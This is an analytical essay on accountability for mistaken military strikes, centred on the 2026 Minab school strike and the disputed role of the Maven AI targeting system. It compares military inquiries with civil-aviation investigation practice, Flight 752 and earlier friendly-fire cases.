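The Minab prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, put the final death toll at 156. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the pupils, 73 were boys and 47 were girls, although many American reports call the school a girls' school.

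Other counts differ, though not greatly. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN fact-finding mission put the figure at 157, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old. *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes a letter in which 25 US senators gave figures of about 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which some news organisations report as the total and others as the number of children alone. That confusion probably explains much of the apparent disagreement about the number of children.

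An Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that in July there was still no complete list of the dead and the number of munitions was unknown. Most accounts mention two Tomahawk missiles. According to the reconstruction, the Pentagon's silence and the Iranian government's political use of the attack both made independent work harder. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group nevertheless compiled names and ages from public sources.

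### A finished report that nobody may read

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Within a week, the Pentagon had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its target. The results indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. This preliminary finding became public on 11 March. According to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

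The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, much as Campbell had brought in outside generals after Kunduz. Officials have not named the general, who members of Congress say submitted a report to Central Command in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He also conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June an NBC News article carried by Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* raised the possibility that the Pentagon would classify the findings. A Pentagon spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation. Asked that month whether he would hold anyone accountable, Trump replied, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty."

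An investigation can technically remain open after the investigator has finished if the convening authority has yet to act on the findings. But here the command that received the report also ran the strikes, and its senior officers reportedly bypassed the warnings. Bringing in an outside general protects the fact-finding from that conflict of interest, but not the handling of the report afterwards. The investigation has also run far past Hegseth's 30-day limit for such inquiries.

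CNN's sources also complained that, as of early July, nobody had ordered a third-stage damage assessment of the Minab strike. Analysts, usually from the DIA, almost always conduct one after a notable strike, reviewing all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The assessment would not have determined who was at fault, but investigators could have used it as evidence. The sources called its absence unprecedented and suspected that leaders were avoiding another embarrassment. In 2025, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the DIA's director later lost his job.

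A US official gave CNN a more innocent explanation, saying that the internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the inquiry needed to be independent of any agency that might have had a part in the strike. This reasoning has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the wrong label and would have been examining its own work. But investigators could have used other analysts, or treated the DIA's review as one piece of evidence among many. The official attributed the delay after April to the complexity of the case, which included failures going back years and several layers of possible missteps.

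Secrecy about the strike has delayed learning as well as accountability. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators. Commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used that information to avoid the same mistake.

Members of Congress have tried several ways to obtain the report. The senators' letter in July asked for an unclassified account. Stewart and Ali report that Kirsten Gillibrand led a group of Democratic senators in appealing for the findings that month. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) reports that a draft Senate defence bill threatened to restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget, and interprets this as a sign of frustration in both parties. Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

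On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect the report after the 3 November elections at the earliest. According to Crust News's summary of the story, the report had been almost finished for months. On 20 October Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the Pentagon would publish the results "when the time comes", according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026). The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report.

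### Whether AI caused the strike

In March, anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the mistake and that human error was more probable, according to Gizmodo. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, also pointed to an intelligence error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a program could have compared many more images or searched the internet.

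By September, officials involved in the review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. In October Bloomberg described this as a finding of the report itself.

The two sets of claims are mostly about different steps in the targeting chain. In March, the main question was who had put a false entry into the database. People seem to have done so, years before Maven came into wide use. The September reports concern what happened to the entry later. It can both be true that AI did not create the mistake and that people relied on AI too much to notice it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that AI turned faulty intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities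 to verify it.

Reports still disagree about how AI was used. Albergotti wrote in March that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that the base would have come from a list prepared in advance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school also gives the software a larger role. The system may have drawn the building from the old list and ranked it highly, in which case both descriptions would be partly right and "recommended" would overstate what the software did. Accounts of Claude's role also differ. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as summarising documents.

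To show that Maven made a difference, an investigator would have to work out what would have happened without it. Old data can lead to deadly strikes without AI, as it did in the Belgrade embassy bombing. But Central Command might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets so quickly by hand. It might have attacked fewer places on the first day or left the school until later, which might have given an analyst time to notice the playground. It might also have struck the school first, because the file described the building as part of a naval base. Records of how Maven ranked the building and who reviewed the ranking would help answer this question, if they exist.

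The sources may also have reasons to shift blame. Officers who approved the target may prefer to blame the software, while its supporters may prefer to blame analysts. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its point about the data is persuasive, because the false label came from a government agency. Its point about deficiencies leaves open whose job it was to identify them. If some personnel expected Maven to do so and Palantir did not, somebody at the Pentagon should have told staff what the software would and would not check. A similar assumption contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, but in that case testers expected people to correct the software's mistakes.

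After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats these functions as a fix for the exact gap that investigators had found. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs.

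The table uses the test from the Black Hawk case, which is whether someone had a duty, the means to perform it and a warning beforehand.

| Task | Who probably had the duty | Reported warning before the strike | What the public still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the target database current | DIA | The analyst's note of 2019; GAO's criticism in 2020 | Who saw the note, and who left the systems unconnected |
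| Revalidating the building | The analysts who reviewed it and their supervisors | Signs of a school in imagery from 2018 | Which images they examined |
| Approving the target | Senior commanders | Alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date | Who overrode the alerts, and whether one concerned this building |
| Explaining Maven's limits to its users | Central Command or the office that approved the software | None reported | What the instructions and training covered |
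| Allowing enough time and staff for checks | Hegseth and the senior commanders | Central Command's memorandum on the risk of misidentification | Whether anyone objected to the schedule |

If the reports are accurate, the strongest case for fault is against the commanders who overrode the alerts, because they had been warned and had the authority to order another check. The case against Maven's users is weaker, since nobody has reported that they were warned about its limits. An inquiry that found only "overreliance on AI" would identify a cause without identifying anyone who failed in a duty.

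### The UN mission's finding

In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that the school building itself had been the intended point of impact. It rejected a stray missile or an attack on the base next door as the cause of the damage. The finding agrees with the leaked American account, in which Central Command aimed at the building believing it was military.

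The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its finding that the US acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission thought the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". Anzalone's summary says that the US "intentionally targeted a school building". The missiles were aimed at the building, but the summary could mislead readers about the attackers' state of mind, since the mission did not accuse anyone of knowing that children were inside.

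Its reasoning depends on the disputed view that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued more modestly in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would breach the law of war whether or not anyone had committed a crime. The organization's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

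The US government rejected the mission's findings without answering them in detail. A White House spokesperson, Anna Kelly, accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said the United States had withdrawn from the Council because of the Council's antisemitism and hostility to America, and so did "not give credibility to findings in this report". The mission's report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, including murder and torture, which makes it hard to dismiss as Iranian propaganda.

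The mission also blamed the United States for a strike that killed 22 civilians at a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day. Central Command denies carrying out that attack. The mission called for full compensation for victims and for independent investigations to hold those responsible to account, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

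The finding of recklessness applies to a state, but a prosecutor would need to prove that a particular person was reckless, so the alerts described by CNN's sources could be decisive. A commander who sees the same warning on hundreds of targets knows that some entries are probably wrong, even without knowing which. If only one in 200 sites listed in old entries had become a civilian building, a list of 1,000 would include about five. It would be difficult to argue that a commander who understood this and attacked without checking had made an honest mistake. That argument would be much easier to make if the alerts appeared on every file regardless of its age, so that experienced officers had learned to ignore them.

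The mission had no access to the alerts or the people who saw them. It wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev.

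## Flight 752 and the civil aviation model of investigation

Reformers who want better investigations of strikes like the one on Minab often point to civil aviation, where specialists investigate crashes to prevent future ones and leave courts and regulators to assign blame.

### Annex 13

The international rules for investigating civil aviation accidents are in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, maintains them. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. It requires each state to have an investigating authority that is independent of its aviation regulators and of anyone else who could interfere. The state where the accident happens normally investigates, but it may delegate the work to another state.

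ICAO defines a cause as something that led to the accident, and specifies that identifying one does not assign fault or liability. Annex 13 does not forbid punishment, but it requires proceedings about blame to run separately from the safety investigation and restricts what investigators may pass to them. Investigators must keep witness statements, cockpit recordings and draft analysis within the safety investigation unless a competent authority decides that releasing them matters more than the likely harm to this and future investigations.

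After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, the English High Court let the police have footage from the cockpit cameras, but not what the pilot had told investigators. An agreement between the Crown Prosecution Service and Britain's accident investigators allows a safety inquiry to take precedence over a criminal one in some circumstances, because witnesses must be able to talk openly and without delay.

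Annex 13 also covers near misses. A "serious incident" is one with a high probability of an accident, and it differs from an accident "only in the result". States must investigate serious incidents involving aircraft of more than 2,250 kilograms. This rule partly corrects for outcome bias. A similar rule in northern Iraq might have led to an investigation of the F-15 pilots' disobedience a week before the Black Hawk shootdown.

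Many states do not fully comply with these rules. An airline industry executive said that states publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate (Lampert, 2026, *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*).

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The best-known investigator of this kind is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless removed one member, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and Brown sued.

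A government can also protect investigators without creating a separate agency. Britain's three accident investigation branches answer to the Department for Transport for their management, but a protocol with the department preserves their independence in investigations.

The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it relies on a "party system". It invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, such as the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union, to help gather facts. They may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis. Lawyers, insurers and people seeking damages cannot be parties, which also excludes most victims' families. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND Corporation study, warned that parties facing expensive lawsuits had a conflict of interest. The armed forces can also be parties. When an Army Black Hawk and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January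 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB led the investigation and the Army was a party.

Federal law bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a suit for damages. In practice, the ban covers the Board's conclusions about the cause, and litigants may still use its investigators' factual reports. Families can sue using the same facts, but they must prove the cause themselves.

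The Board can only make recommendations. It can't punish anyone or change a regulation. The transportation secretary has 90 days to reply to recommendations addressed to the department.

### The Air Force's two boards

The US Air Force makes a similar separation when it investigates its own crashes, using two boards. The safety board works first and may promise witnesses confidentiality. Commanders cannot use what those witnesses say to discipline them, and the Air Force does not release it to the public or to litigants. The safety board then gives the wreckage analysis, flight data and other factual material to an accident board. The accident board interviews the witnesses again, without promising confidentiality, and publishes a report.

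American courts have long accepted this privilege. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), an injured pilot had sued the makers of an ejection seat, who then sought the confidential statements from the crash investigation. The Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release them.

Having two boards takes more time and money, and a witness may be more guarded with the second. But a commander can receive evidence of a serious failing without anyone disclosing the confidential interviews. Israel's FFAM, by contrast, sends its findings to the lawyer who decides whether to prosecute, so soldiers have less reason to believe they can speak candidly without risk.

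The privilege has seldom helped anyone learn from a mistaken strike. On the first day, Perry replaced the safety investigation of the Black Hawk shootdown with an accident investigation. No confidential safety investigation seems to have accompanied the public inquiries into the Kunduz, Kabul and Baghuz strikes.

### Just culture

Confidentiality protects testimony, but an organisation also needs a policy for people who admit mistakes. A just culture protects people who report honest errors and still sanctions recklessness and deliberate violations. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out a widely used version for hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), in which the organisation's response depends on what the person chose to do, regardless of how much harm resulted.

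| Conduct | What the person did | Usual response | Example from targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Made a slip or lapse without choosing to take a risk | Support the person and fix the system | An analyst mistypes one digit of a grid reference |
| Risky behaviour | Took a shortcut without seeing the risk, or believing it justified | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut | AWACS crews stop handing over helicopters between controllers |
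| Recklessness | Saw a substantial, unjustified risk and took it anyway | Discipline | A commander who knows that a target file is probably wrong orders an attack without checking |

The middle category is the hardest to apply. James Reason, a psychologist who helped develop the idea, recommended a substitution test, in which investigators consider whether other people with the same training and experience would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the person involved will do little good. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would almost certainly pass, since the Army had taught its crews to trust the system.

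But an analyst with bad habits can pass the test if the whole profession shares them, for example if every analyst approves targets after 20 seconds. Reviewers then have to apply the test to the official who set the pace of work or the training, and ask what other competent officials would have done. Most just-culture policies concentrate on front-line staff and give little guidance on that step.

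Sidney Dekker argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and reckless conduct matters more than where it is drawn. On this view, an act is reckless only once someone with authority classifies it that way. A commander who classifies a subordinate's error may have a stake in the result.

### Whether protection increases reporting

The best evidence comes from near misses. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a hill after a misunderstanding, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had almost hit the same hill after the same misunderstanding, but that airline had not shared the warning with others. The Federal Aviation Administration then offered pilots protection for reporting mistakes, but few trusted their own regulator enough to do so. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.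 It has since received about two million.

Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported errors. Peter Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) describes an increase from about 15 reports a year to more than 900. Punishment seems to discourage reporting. After Dutch prosecutors charged controllers over a near collision at Schiphol airport in 1998, reporting fell by about half, according to Dekker.

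These figures are from before-and-after comparisons, not experiments. Denmark also made it an offence not to report, so the increase cannot be attributed to protection alone. The additional reports give investigators much more information, but they do not prove that flying became safer.

The evidence is even less direct for strikes. NASA's scheme protects pilots from penalties for inadvertent violations but does not cover accidents or crimes, so it is weak evidence about people who have just killed someone. Pilots who report a confusing approach also help protect themselves, whereas analysts who report a confusing target file protect strangers in another country. Confidentiality might still help, since many soldiers and marines told surveyors that they would not report a comrade for harming a civilian. But it removes only the fear of punishment, and loyalty to comrades may discourage reporting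 as much.

### The shootdown of Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran was expecting an American attack. A few hours earlier it had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defences were on high alert, but the government had left Tehran's airspace open. At 6:12 a.m. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off for Kyiv. Two minutes later a battery of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) began firing at it. All 176 people on board died, including 81 Iranians and 57 Canadians, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026).

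Iran's civil aviation investigators published their final report in March 2021. By their account, the crew of a Russian-made Tor missile launcher failed to realign it properly after moving it. A radar measures a target's direction from its own reference for north, and this launcher's reference was wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the capital from the south-west.

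The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Under Iranian procedures, an operator who could not reach the centre was not allowed to fire. The operator fired anyway, and launched a second missile about 30 seconds later because the target was still flying.

The Tor crew's rules, as Iran describes them, did not allow it to fire in self-defence when it lacked a proper link to headquarters, as the rules of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 did. The Tor operator therefore failed in a clear duty, even if the misalignment was an honest error. Someone had also decided to leave the airspace open on a night when Iran expected missiles, and the danger of that decision was clear without radar.

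### An investigation by the state that fired

According to DW's *ICJ* (2023), Iran denied for three days that it had shot down the aircraft, then admitted that the IRGC had fired two missiles. IranWire reports that officials blamed "human error" in operating the air-defence system. Iran was in charge of the investigation under Annex 13 because the airliner crashed there.

Other countries had only limited rights in the investigation. Ukraine could send a representative because the aircraft and airline were Ukrainian. A state with many citizens among the dead, such as Canada, may appoint an expert who can visit the site, see the factual information that the investigators release, and receive the final report, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. Such a state cannot interview a missile crew. French specialists did not read the flight recorders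 until July 2020. The recorders could show what happened to the aircraft but not why the operator fired, so Iran's civil investigators depended largely on the armed forces' account of that decision.

Canada set up a forensic team under Jeff Yaworski, a former intelligence official, which reported in June 2021. The team had access to classified intelligence but not to witnesses or evidence in Iran. It found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown. It accepted that misalignment was possible but criticised Iran for not supporting its account with evidence. It held Iran's civil and military leaders responsible for reckless decisions, including leaving the airspace open.

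Courts in Canada and Iran did assign fault, but they reached different conclusions. In 2021 an Ontario judge ruled that the attack was intentional, in a suit that Iran did not defend. The court later awarded more than $80 million to the families of six victims, according to TRENDS MENA. In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten members of the armed forces. It found that the launcher's commander had fired against orders and imposed a sentence of 13 years in prison. The others received between one and three years.

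| Body | Evidence available | Conclusion about the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's civil investigators | Wreckage, flight recorders, the military's account | Human error and misidentification |
| Canadian forensic team | Intelligence and public sources | No sign of planning; recklessness by several authorities |
| Ontario court | The families' evidence, with no defence from Iran | An intentional attack, more likely than not |
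| Iranian military court | Military evidence, mostly unpublished | The commander disobeyed orders |

The convictions are the clearest exception so far to the claim that targeting errors very rarely lead to one. But the court published neither the defendants' names nor most of its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it convicted the right people. Victims' families called the trial a sham that protected senior officials.

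### The international cases

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing two international cases against Iran. Neither appears to have produced a ruling on whether Iran broke the law.

The four states filed the earlier case at the International Court of Justice in July 2023, under the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against civil aviation, after they and Iran failed to agree on arbitration (International Court of Justice, *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings*, 2023). According to VOA's *Four Countries Ask International Court to Hold Iran Responsible for Airliner Downing*, they accuse Iran of failing to take "all practicable measures" to prevent the shootdown and then failing to investigate it fairly and transparently. They want an apology and compensation for the families. Iran objected to the court's jurisdiction in January 2025, and the four states replied in May.

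The other case began in January 2024 before the ICAO Council, the agency's 36-state governing body. It concerns Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which prohibits the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. According to Iran's application to the International Court of Justice (2025), Iran objected that the four states had not negotiated first and that Britain had no standing without proof that its nationals were on board. The Council rejected the objections in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the court. The appeal has paused the ICAO case, according to *Chronology of Justice*, a timeline by the families' campaign PS752 Justice. The four states filed their written response to the appeal on 27 March 2026.

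On the same day, the ICAO Council amended Annex 13 to deal with investigations in which a state has a conflict of interest. The families' association had campaigned for the change for six years. ICAO now encourages such a state to delegate the investigation, or to invite ICAO or other states to observe it. ICAO also clarified that investigators must finish their work even when someone may have attacked the aircraft deliberately.

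The amendment would still not have taken the investigation away from Iran. Delegation remains voluntary and appears only in guidance, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). The changes apply from November 2028. Delegation can work, as it did in 2014 when Ukraine handed the investigation of Flight 17 to the Dutch Safety Board. But Ukraine did not want to protect the people who shot down the plane, so it had much less to lose by giving up control than Iran would have had.

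### What transfers to military targeting

Separating learning from punishment should transfer best, since the Air Force already does this after crashes. Armed forces could also adopt the duty to investigate near misses, and they already record much of the sensor data these investigations need. Any two-track review of AI-assisted targeting would also need records of what the software displayed and what its users did.

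Separating safety investigations from blame works in civil aviation partly because there are other ways to hold people responsible and compensate families. Regulators can take away a licence, prosecutors can bring charges, and a 1999 treaty requires airlines to pay compensation on international flights, up to a set amount per passenger, without proof of fault. A passenger's family therefore loses little when the safety investigation avoids blame. A family in Minab or Kabul has almost none of these alternatives. If the military gives witnesses confidentiality but never opens a second inquiry to determine fault, the family gets less than it would from a single ordinary investigation.

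Secrecy makes publication harder but need not prevent it. Civil investigators also keep some evidence private, including cockpit audio and the names of those involved, and still publish facts, causes and recommendations. The Navy released a detailed account of the Gettysburg shootdown with sensitive parts removed. A military has good reason to hide how well a sensor works or who supplied a tip, but much less reason to hide the fact that nobody checked a seven-year-old image.

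Flight 752 shows that a technically competent investigation cannot earn trust if the investigator depends on the suspect for evidence. Copying Annex 13 would not solve this problem for air strikes, because its basic rule gives the investigation to the country where the harm occurred. Iran would therefore investigate both Flight 752, where it would be judging its own forces, and the Minab strike, where it could not see the enemy's records. A state at war is unlikely to give a foreign investigator the necessary access to its records and witnesses. A domestic agency outside the chain of command is more realistic, though its independence would depend on the government whose forces it was investigating.

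People at risk from military targeting errors also have less influence than airline passengers. Airlines and regulators answer to passengers, who can refuse to fly, and to the governments of those killed. The families of Flight 752's victims had the support of Canada and three other states, and still waited six years for a voluntary guideline. Afghan and Syrian villagers usually had no government able to press the United States on their behalf.

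The main difference between airline crashes and military strikes is that an airline never plans to kill its passengers, so every fatal crash is a failure. A commander may lawfully approve a strike that staff expect to kill two civilians. If two die, a safety investigator may have no error to explain, even though the families have suffered the same loss. If 12 die, the gap between the estimate and the result is worth investigating, whether or not the strike was lawful. But if the estimate was 12 and 12 die, the important question is whether the commander should have accepted that number, and crash investigators don't have to make that kind of judgment.

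## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the main cases by date, followed by two friendly-fire incidents in which people identified the targets with little help from software. The reported causes for Minab come from leaks.

| Case | Machine's role | Main causes found | Who convened the review | Highest sanction | Time to publication | Lessons adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
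| Vincennes, 1988 | Recorded correct data, which the crew misread | Stress; expectation of attack | US Central Command | None | Seven weeks | Better displays recommended |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Gave unclear identity signals | Misidentification; poor coordination | Defence secretary | Reprimands, years off flying; one trial, ending in acquittal | Three months | Shared schedules; new radios |
| Patriots, 2003 | Misclassified one jet; fired at a false track and hit another | Software criteria; training; missing equipment | RAF, Central Command, US Army | None confirmed; one reprimand recommended | 14 months (Tornado); Army reports classified | Tighter firing authority; some new training |
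| Kunduz, 2015 | Data link failed | Human error; breach of the rules of engagement | Commander of US forces in Afghanistan | Removal from command | Seven months | No-strike lists loaded before take-off |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Showed the airliner on a false course | Misaligned launcher; firing without permission | Iranian government | 13 years in prison | 14 months | Voluntary international guidance |
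| Kabul, 2021 | Supplied video | Confirmation bias; poor communication | Defence secretary | None | Two months (summary) | Bias training, later cut |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Supplied video | Misidentification; breach of procedure | Israeli general staff | Dismissal from post | Four days | New approval rules; joint cell with aid groups |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Failed to identify friendly jets | Faulty equipment; wrong decision to fire | US Navy | Loss of command | One year | Aegis repairs; new training |
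| Minab, 2026 | Reportedly recommended the target | Old data; overreliance on AI | Pentagon | None known | Unpublished after nine months | New data checks in Maven |
| Tarnak Farm, 2002 | Minor | Pilots' indiscipline | US and Canada | Reprimand, loss of pay, end of Air Force flying | Ten weeks | Study of ways to identify friendly troops |
| Nasiriyah, 2003 | Minor | Controller's mistake; poor communications | US Central Command | Discipline recommended | One year | None in the public summary |

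Neither the number of deaths nor the speed of the review predicts the sanction. The contrast between the Vincennes and the Gettysburg shows this for deaths. The World Central Kitchen and Kabul inquiries were both quick, but the first led to dismissals and the second to no punishment.

### Tarnak Farm and Nasiriyah

On the night of 17 April 2002, Canadian soldiers were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training site near Kandahar, Afghanistan. Two American F-16 pilots on their way home saw the firing and thought they were under attack, although the weapons posed no threat at their altitude. The wingman, Major Harry Schmidt, asked to fire his cannon. *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002) reports that controllers aboard an AWACS told him to stand by and later to hold fire. The lead pilot, Major William Umbach, warned him to make sure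 the people below were not friendly. Schmidt declared self-defence and dropped a 500-pound bomb, which killed four soldiers and injured eight.

An American and a Canadian general jointly led one inquiry, and Canada's defence minister ordered another. The two boards exchanged raw evidence but analysed it separately, according to the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Final Report*. Both blamed the pilots. The Canadian board also examined why the pilots had made the mistake, and found that their squadron's planning process had filtered out airspace information that might have prevented the attack, and that neither they nor the AWACS crew knew about the firing range. It also found that Schmidt had not marked the location properly, so he could not send the coordinates that might have let headquarters connect the firing with the exercise.

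The Air Force charged Schmidt with involuntary manslaughter and aggravated assault but dropped those charges in June 2003, according to the Canadian news feature *INDEPTH*. That month, Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson reprimanded Umbach and offered Schmidt a hearing before a commander instead of a trial. The U.S. Air Force's *AF won’t court-martial F-16 pilots* describes this procedure. Schmidt demanded a court-martial but changed his mind a year later. Carlson found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. Carlson accused Schmidt of "willful misconduct" and of using self-defence as a pretext to attack. The penalty looks light for those accusations, and a commander's finding of this kind is not a criminal conviction.

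At Nasiriyah in Iraq, on 23 March 2003, two Air Force A-10 attack planes fired on a company of US Marines who were fighting Iraqi forces near a bridge. The Associated Press (2004) reported that eighteen Marines died in the day's fighting and that investigators could not establish whether Iraqi or American fire killed ten of them. The Marine air controller who cleared the attack was south-east of the bridge and did not realise that the vehicles north of it were American. According to the NZ Herald, his immediate commander had authorised him to call in aircraft.

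An Air Force general led the inquiry board. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), the board found that the pilots had "acted appropriately based on the information they possessed", and cited poor communications and a battle plan that changed during the fighting. CBS News' *Friendly Fire Marred Iraq 'Battle'* reports that the board cleared the controller of negligence and recklessness but recommended administrative or disciplinary action against him. According to Salon (2004), nearly every eyewitness account contradicted the board's low estimate of how many Marines the jets hit.

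### Where fault drops out

Blame can disappear at six points between an error and a finding of fault.

Many people contribute to most of these errors, and each can point to someone else's conduct. That helped several officers after the Black Hawk shootdown, and Margulies defended the lack of prosecutions over Kunduz in a similar way. But the Gettysburg investigators held the captain responsible even though they acknowledged failures all around the captain. The joint board on Tarnak Farm ranked the contributions. It named the pilots' indiscipline as the cause and called failings in their chain of command "contributing factors". Ranking keeps fault from being spread among so many people that no one is held responsible, though it can also leave the more senior ones with too little of the blame.

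Compliance with procedure seems to matter most. At Kunduz and Tarnak Farm, in the World Central Kitchen strike and in the shootdown of Flight 752, investigators or courts found that someone had broken a specific order or rule, and in each case somebody lost a post, pay or liberty. Reviewers concluded that the captain of the Vincennes, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the Kabul strike cell had acted within the rules or prudently, and nobody was punished. Captain Wickson is an exception, because he was reprimanded for the Black Hawk shootdown although the accident board's president thought he had followed the rules of engagement. The Nasiriyah controller is another, at least if the Marine Corps acted on the recommendation. With so few cases, the pattern is only suggestive, and cause and effect may be partly reversed, since investigators who want to punish someone will look harder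 for a broken rule.

The high legal threshold prevents convictions more than findings of fault. The World Central Kitchen case, for example, ended without charges, but two officers lost their posts. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that debates about responsibility for such weapons neglect this "administrative accountability", which can include both individual sanctions and organisational reform. Almost every sanction in the table is administrative. Dickinson admits that this form of accountability depends on officials being willing to use it.

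That willingness is doubtful when the convening authority has a stake in the result. McKenzie advised against punishing his own strike cell after Kabul, and the Minab report went to the command that had carried out the strike. After an errant Marine mortar round killed two Marines in Fallujah in 2004, investigators recommended punishing three officers, but a superior rejected the recommendation, according to an NPR investigation carried by Michigan Public (2023). Many survivors and bereaved families did not learn the cause for years. Campbell is the clearest counterexample, since he disciplined people under his own command after Kunduz, including a general. After Tarnak Farm, the U.S. Air Force moved the disciplinary decision away from the officer who commanded air operations over Afghanistan. Its published reasons included his workload and the pilots' assignment to another unit.

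Missing or secret evidence can prevent a finding even when everyone involved wants one. The A-10s' gun cameras recorded the attack at Nasiriyah, but nobody preserved the tapes, although an inquiry was obviously coming. General John Abizaid, then head of Central Command, wrote that the loss "did hamper investigative efforts". The military still cannot say whether software helped choose the target in the strike that killed al-Rawi. But even good evidence may not lead to discipline, as the Vincennes investigators recommended none despite having complete sensor tapes showing that the crew was wrong.

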